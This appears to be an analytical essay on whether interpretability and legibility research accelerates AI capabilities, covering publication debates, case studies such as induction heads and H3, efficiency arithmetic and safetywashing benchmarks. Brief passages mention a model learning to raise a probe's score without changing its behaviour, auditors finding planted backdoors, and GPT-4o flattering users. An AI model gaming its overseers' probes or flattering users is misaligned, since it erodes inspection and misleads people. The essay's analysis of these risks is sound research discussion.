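Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. It commits them to safety controls and audits but, as Gan points out, sets no penalties and no limits on speed. The audits could benefit developers of legible models if they made those models easier to approve. In Gan's model, audits might also encourage more safety work, but they don't slow the race, because each laboratory still gains as much from moving faster as it would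 without them.

Amodei argues that it is too early to require companies to inspect their models' internals, because it isn't clear what a law should specify. He prefers that companies disclose their safety practices, including how they use interpretability to test models before release. A requirement to build legible models would be hard to write for the same reason. For example, if regulators tested only concept accuracy, a concept bottleneck model could pass even if its concept scores also carried information beyond the named concepts.

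## Whether legibility research speeds up capabilities

A discovery about how models work may also show how to make them better, and developers who care little about safety can use it too. Some researchers therefore worry that legibility research shortens the time available for making powerful AI safe. Based on public evidence, this research seems to have had little effect on capabilities so far, but researchers disagree about whether that will last.

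### Why understanding might do harm

People can usually improve a system more easily once they understand it, and AI developers read each other's papers, so improvements spread. If this speeds up capabilities more than safety research, there is less time to solve the safety problems before dangerous models arrive. The goal is therefore differential progress, which means advancing safety faster than dangerous capabilities.

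More efficient training would also weaken one possible safeguard. *The Closing Window* (2026) discusses rules that apply to training runs above a certain amount of compute. The threshold has to fall as training becomes more efficient, and eventually someone could train a dangerous model on a cluster too small to monitor. If a new method cut the compute needed by a factor of 1.27, the threshold would have to fall by 21%.

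In *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?*, Marius and Lawrence describe three ways interpretability research could advance capabilities. An attempt to make a network legible might directly make it more capable. A finding might give someone else the idea for a better model. Or a tool might speed up ordinary development, for example by helping engineers check whether fine-tuning has taught a model a particular concept. In 2023, they knew of no case of the first kind and two papers that had taken an idea from interpretability.

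They don't find this record very reassuring. They suspect a tool's usefulness for capabilities grows roughly in proportion to its usefulness for safety. If so, interpretability may have been harmless only because it was weak. Lucius, one of several researchers they asked, thinks safety may require understanding language models well enough to write one by hand, without any training, that performs about as well as GPT-2. He expects that level of understanding to carry a high risk of massive capability improvements.

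Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the risks of advanced AI, holds a similar view. Soares supports interpretability research and guessed in 2023 that the field was not close to insights that would greatly improve capabilities. But he expects researchers to find serious capability improvements before they learn enough to make AI safe. Ideally, he would like to see a large community of interpretability researchers who share their work freely with each other, keep it from everyone else and promise not to use it to advance capabilities.

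### The case for publishing anyway

One reply is that transparency research has not affected general capabilities so far. Dan H, a safety researcher, says this on the Effective Altruism Forum and counts it as evidence of differential progress. Stephen Casper, another researcher whom Marius and Lawrence consulted, says that methods for making networks more interpretable, such as modularity and bottlenecks, usually make them perform worse. His claim matches most of the experiments on built-in structure, but it does not cover tools that researchers apply to a trained model, which don't change its performance.

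Others think that understanding models helps safety more than it helps capabilities. A commenter on Marius and Lawrence's post argues that publishing adds proportionally more to interpretability than to capabilities, because far fewer people work on interpretability. A commenter on *Interpretability Externalities Case Study*, a forum essay from September 2023, argues instead that people are more likely to use any given finding for capabilities than for safety, because safety is harder and fewer people work on it.

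But, as a reply in the same discussion points out, the number of people who might use a finding doesn't determine who gains most from it. Capabilities may be easier to improve because there are many ways to do it, in which case one more adds little. If nobody has a workable approach to safety, a finding that supplies one could be worth far more.

Neel Nanda, who works on interpretability at Google DeepMind, opposes secrecy mainly because the field is still bad at understanding models and needs many more people. Some of them will have to come from universities and from outside the safety community, and they need to be able to read existing work to build on it. Nanda would rather researchers avoid projects that are harmful to publish than do them in private. Marius and Lawrence list further drawbacks of secrecy, such as less feedback and fewer ways for newcomers to get noticed. They recommend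 that researchers first show risky findings to a few trusted people and publish the rest widely.

Treating safety and capabilities as two quantities to compare may also be a mistake. *Deconfusing "Capabilities vs. Alignment"* separates small improvements to existing designs from the discovery of new ones. Its author expects most interpretability research, except tools that visualise training, to contribute little to small improvements, because engineers can try changes faster than current tools can analyse them. The author is less certain about new designs and doubts that anyone can easily predict which finding will lead to one.

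This is a fair criticism of broad claims about "interpretability", and it means that the evidence has to come from particular cases. But the worry still applies to any single tool that improves models.

### Induction heads and state-space models

The case forum writers cite most began in 2022, when researchers at Anthropic described induction heads, which are attention heads that continue a pattern from earlier in the text. If a text has mentioned "Ada Lovelace" and "Ada" comes up again, an induction head attends to the first mention and makes "Lovelace" more likely.

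In December 2022, the H3 paper proposed a language model built on state-space layers instead of attention. An attention layer compares each token with every earlier one, so doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the computation. A state-space layer keeps a running summary, and its computation grows only slightly faster than the length of the text. However, the summary can lose details that the model needs later.

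H3's designers used a test called associative recall, in which a model sees pairs of symbols and must then give the partner of one of them. According to *Interpretability Externalities Case Study*, the H3 paper sketches how a two-layer attention model can solve this test and credits the construction to the induction-heads work. The paper on Hyena, a later design that builds on H3, says the work "would not have been possible" without several sources of inspiration, including research on the mechanisms of transformers.

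Interpretability research did influence H3, and Marius and Lawrence say the researchers involved confirmed this, but the size of the influence is less clear. The state-space approach came from earlier work on compressing the history of a sequence, which owed nothing to induction heads. Interpretability researchers had clearly described something that attention does well, and H3's designers tried to reproduce it. They would probably have noticed that state-space models were weak at this anyway, since language models often need to repeat a name or a phrase, but a precise description may have saved them some time.

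The forum essay's author thought this type of architecture was unlikely to become the state of the art. One commenter knew of other papers that credited interpretability for an advance, but didn't know of any whose advance had contributed to leading models. Both judgements date from 2023, so they don't rule out a later influence.

### Attention sinks, positions and image classifiers

Christopher Potts of Stanford gives a longer list of successes in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (2025). He wrote it to defend the field against the charge that it doesn't improve models, so he had a strong reason to look for good examples.

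| What researchers studied | What Potts says followed |
|---|---|
| Which parts of an image a classifier responds to (2013) | A state-of-the-art image classifier |
| Induction heads | Better state-space models, including H3 and BASED |
| Register tokens, blank inputs that a network can use as working space | Better vision transformers |
| Attention sinks, tokens that draw a lot of attention but carry little relevant information | Fundamental improvements to models |
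| How transformers represent the order of words | Much longer usable texts |

In the oldest and most direct case, Matthew Zeiler and Rob Fergus developed a method for seeing what an image network responds to, then used it themselves to find a better network. But other teams were also improving image classifiers quickly through trial and error. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites an earlier estimate that the compute needed for a given accuracy on ImageNet, a standard image test, has halved about every nine months. At that pace, others would probably have matched a modest gain within months.

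The work on attention sinks and word order probably matters more for language models, but it is harder to classify. Potts concedes that such analyses can be informal and rely on intuition, but still counts them as interpretability. Engineers investigating why a model fails on long texts would look at its attention patterns even if the field of interpretability did not exist, so a ban on publishing circuit diagrams would not have stopped them.

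Potts gives no sizes for these gains. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) suggests that most changes to language models since the first transformers have been modest. It estimates how much less compute a given performance took at 2023 budgets, compared with a decade earlier:

352 × 3.7 × 2.6 ≈ 3,400 times less.

The factor of 352 comes from replacing LSTMs, an older kind of language network, with transformers. The factor of 3.7 comes from Chinchilla, a 2022 study of how to divide compute between model size and training data. All the other improvements in the estimate together contribute a factor of 2.6, which would have to include any gains from attention sinks and better positional encodings. However, the estimate would miss a benefit that appears only on very long texts.

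How much interpretability has advanced capabilities depends heavily on how it is defined. One forum essay counts Chinchilla as an example of understanding that advanced capabilities. If Chinchilla counts as interpretability, the field has contributed a factor of 3.7, which is a substantial effect. But the Chinchilla researchers compared the losses of many models without needing to know what any neuron was doing, so the study provides little evidence about the danger of making models legible.

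### The challenge to name one advance

In a forum debate, a participant asked for one example of a substantial state-of-the-art advance that transparency work had decisively influenced. Another named Hyena, based on the work it cites.

Hyena is a weak answer because a citation shows influence, but not the decisive influence the challenge requires, and in 2023 the design had not displaced the transformer. The 2013 image classifier is a better answer because its designers used their own method to improve on the best existing network, though it is debatable whether the advance was substantial. For language models, none of the public cases clearly meets the challenge. The attention-sink work comes closest, if informal analysis counts.

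The public record is also incomplete. A laboratory that used interpretability to improve a commercial model would have good reason not to publish the details, and interpretability may influence people without being cited. One forum participant compares the early work of Chris Olah, a founder of the field, to a good algebra textbook, which improves its readers' thinking in ways that nobody can later trace back to the book.

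There is little evidence that legibility research has sped up capabilities, but that doesn't by itself show that it favours safety, because there is also little evidence that it has made AI safer. Potts doubts that interpretability has come close to doing so. In 2025, a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o began to flatter its users excessively. As far as the public knows, people noticed the problem from the model's behaviour and fixed it by changing its training and instructions, without finding a circuit responsible for it.

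### Using interpretability during training

Newer projects use interpretability directly in training, so a good result would immediately improve the model. The clearest published example in language-model pretraining is Meta's CoCoMix, which needed fewer training tokens but probably not less compute.

*Intentional design*, from the interpretability company Goodfire, sets out a plan to use interpretability tools to control what a model learns from each piece of training data. In *Don't Fight Backprop*, an interview on The Cognitive Revolution podcast, Goodfire's Dan Balsam and Tom McGrath present an early demonstration that combines probes of the model's internal state with reinforcement learning to reduce hallucinations, the false statements that language models make up.

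A model that invents fewer facts is safer in some uses and also a better product. Neel Nanda expected interpretability-assisted training to have both effects, but still thought it important to practise, partly to find out whether it breaks the interpretability tools. *Goodfire and training on interpretability* discusses that risk. If training rewards a model for its score on a probe, the model may learn to improve the score without changing the underlying behaviour, which makes the probe less useful for inspection. A commenter replies that some AI designs could safely connect interpretability to the reward, and compares this to human compassion.

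If the tool does degrade, developers get a more capable model and lose a way of checking it, both of which damage differential progress.

These projects could matter more than the architectural cases. *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a February 2026 Epoch AI essay by Anson Ho, argues that better data may account for most of the recent gains in training efficiency. If so, a tool that showed developers which data to use, or what a model was learning from it, would target the largest source of those gains. So far, Goodfire's plan is only a statement of what the company hopes to do.

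### Three ways legibility and efficiency can be linked

The structure that makes a model legible might also help it learn faster. If this were true in general, every advance in legible design would also advance capabilities. So far, the evidence for it comes mostly from small tasks where experts supply labels or the correct modules, not from language models.

An interpretability tool might instead help people find improvements to ordinary, opaque models. Induction heads, Zeiler and Fergus's classifier and Goodfire's plan are all examples. The improved model doesn't have to be legible, so the interpretability tax offers no protection against this route. For leading models, this route is the more plausible source of harm.

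Efficient models can also be somewhat legible by accident, and mixture-of-experts (MoE) routing is the main example. Interpretability research on experts didn't produce MoE's compute savings, and developers would have kept the design even if every expert had been unreadable. MoE's efficiency is therefore not evidence that legibility research speeds up capabilities, though it would become relevant if someone used a finding about experts to build a better router.

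### How many months a gain is worth

Suppose a discovery lets developers reach the same performance with g times less compute. Other improvements already make training r times more efficient each year, so after t months they have multiplied efficiency by r^(t/12). Setting this equal to g gives the number of months of ordinary progress that the discovery is worth:

t = 12 × ln g / ln r.

CoCoMix used 21.5% fewer tokens. If it saved the same share of compute, g would be 1.27, and with r = 3 the result would be 12 × 0.239 / 1.099 = 2.6 months.

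The value of r is very uncertain. Ho's best guess is 10, with an 80% chance that the true value is between 2 and 50. The same discovery would be worth 1.2 months if r is 10, and between 0.7 and 4.1 months across that range. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, from October 2026, uses 3.22. That figure was published more recently, but it is based on the falling price of running open-weight models, not on the compute needed to train them. The highest estimate in the table, from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, measures how quickly later models match a capability level that others have already reached.

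| Source of the growth rate | r | Worth of a 1.27-fold gain | Worth of a tenfold gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining compute, 2012 to 2023 | 2.7 | 2.9 months | 28 months |
| Round figure | 3 | 2.6 months | 25 months |
| Price of running open-weight models | 3.22 | 2.5 months | 24 months |
| Epoch AI, best guess | 10 | 1.2 months | 12 months |
| MIRI, high estimate | 60 | 0.7 months | 7 months |

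A single discovery adds less when the field is already moving faster, but estimates of the field's speed are rough. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) compared individual models directly and found rates of progress from 2-fold to 400-fold a year, with a median near 10-fold, and it describes this method as quite unreliable.

The last column is there because of an example from Marius and Lawrence, who think a breakthrough in understanding superposition could reduce the compute that transformers need by a factor of ten. They warn that a few findings will probably have most of the impact, so five harmless publications are little evidence that the sixth will be harmless. The history of language models supports this warning. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* attributes 72% of the measured progress, on a logarithmic scale, to the move to transformers alone.

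Even these figures overstate how much sooner a dangerous model would arrive, because developers also keep buying more compute. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the growth in training compute for the largest models at about five times a year. If that continues and r is 3, effective compute grows by a factor of 3 × 5 = 15 a year, and a 1.27-fold gain brings a given capability forward by only 12 × 0.239 / ln 15 ≈ 1.1 months. With r = 10, the shift is about three weeks.

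The formula also assumes that everyone adopts the discovery, that its gains add fully to those from existing methods, and that nobody else would have made it. If another team would have made it a year later, the discovery puts AI ahead of schedule only for that year.

Repeated discoveries are more serious than a single one. If interpretability research produced a new 1.27-fold gain every year, r would rise from 3 to 3.81 and algorithmic progress would be about 22% faster. After five years, developers would be 13 months further along than without these gains. A tool that speeds up research in general therefore deserves more caution than a finding about one circuit.

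People also disagree about how many months early would be too many for capabilities to arrive. One forum participant would accept six months if, five years from now, everyone could look inside their models fairly easily. Six months of algorithmic progress corresponds to a total gain of about 1.7 with r = 3, or 3.2 with r = 10.

### Testing for differential progress

The months of capability progress that research adds should be weighed against its safety benefit. Dan H proposes testing whether a piece of research improves the safety property it targets and whether it also improves general skills such as coding. Research that improves only the safety property probably advances safety more than capabilities.

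Much depends on how researchers measure the safety property. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, examined whether safety benchmarks measure anything other than general capability. They gave each of 26 chat models a capability score, using the weighted combination of ordinary benchmarks that best captures how the models differ. This score accounted for about 71% of the variation between them. They then calculated the correlation between the models' ranking on this score and their ranking on each safety benchmark, where 100% means identical rankings.

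| Benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral considerations | 82% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 81% |
| MT-Bench | Gives answers that people prefer | 79% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treats demographic groups alike | 33% |
| GCG | Resists automatically generated attacks | −28% |
| Sycophancy | Doesn't just repeat the user's opinion | −67% |

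Ren and colleagues found that about half of the safety benchmarks they studied correlated strongly with capability. For comparison, ordinary capability benchmarks correlate with each other at 67.5% on average, and the researchers count anything below 40% as low. They call it safetywashing when a company raises its score on a strongly correlated safety benchmark by training a bigger model, then advertises the result as progress on safety. They also note that people tend to count work as safety research because a safety team released it, which is a fair warning to interpretability researchers.

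They left out transparency because it had no well-established benchmarks. Their test would be worth applying to legibility scores, and some would probably do badly. In the Guide Labs study, all four legibility scores improved as the company used more compute, so a larger model would look more legible even without new ideas about legibility. Circuit size in OpenAI's weight-sparse models might do better, since longer training improved the models' predictions but generally made their circuits larger.

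Passing the test isn't enough, because a random number would also be uncorrelated with capability. The correlation can also depend on small choices, such as how a benchmark is scored. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, tested models on R-Judge, which asks whether a record of an AI agent's actions is unsafe. Balanced accuracy, which counts safe and unsafe records equally, correlated at 0.71 with general knowledge. The share of safe records that a model correctly called safe correlated at only 0.16. That second correlation had been 0.85 when they tested nine models instead of 20, so correlations from only a few models can easily be misleading.

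*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) found that benchmarks for the same safety concept, such as bias or refusing harmful requests, often rank models in unrelated or even opposite orders. A researcher therefore can't assume that results on one safety benchmark will hold on another.

The safetywashing test also evaluates a benchmark, whereas a funder or journal has to judge a piece of research. That would involve training or adjusting the same model with and without the new method. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* gives a suitable measure for capabilities, the compute-equivalent gain, which is the compute the old method needs to reach a given performance divided by the compute the new method needs. This ratio can be used directly as g.

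Suppose a new tool has a compute-equivalent gain of 1.05 and raises the share of planted backdoors that auditors find from 40% to 60%. With r = 3, the tool would advance capabilities by about half a month. If auditors had been improving by 20 percentage points a year without it, the tool would advance safety by a year. It would then help safety much more than capabilities, as long as finding planted backdoors is a good guide to finding real ones. These numbers are invented, but a research team could measure each of them.

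Such an experiment would miss an idea that helps someone else years later. Commenters on Marius and Lawrence's post suggested looking for this influence by asking good machine-learning engineers what others should read to get better at the job. One commenter put the odds at about four to one that none of Olah's interpretability work would be among the ten most common answers. Another thought his work had a better chance than that, but wouldn't bet on it at even odds.
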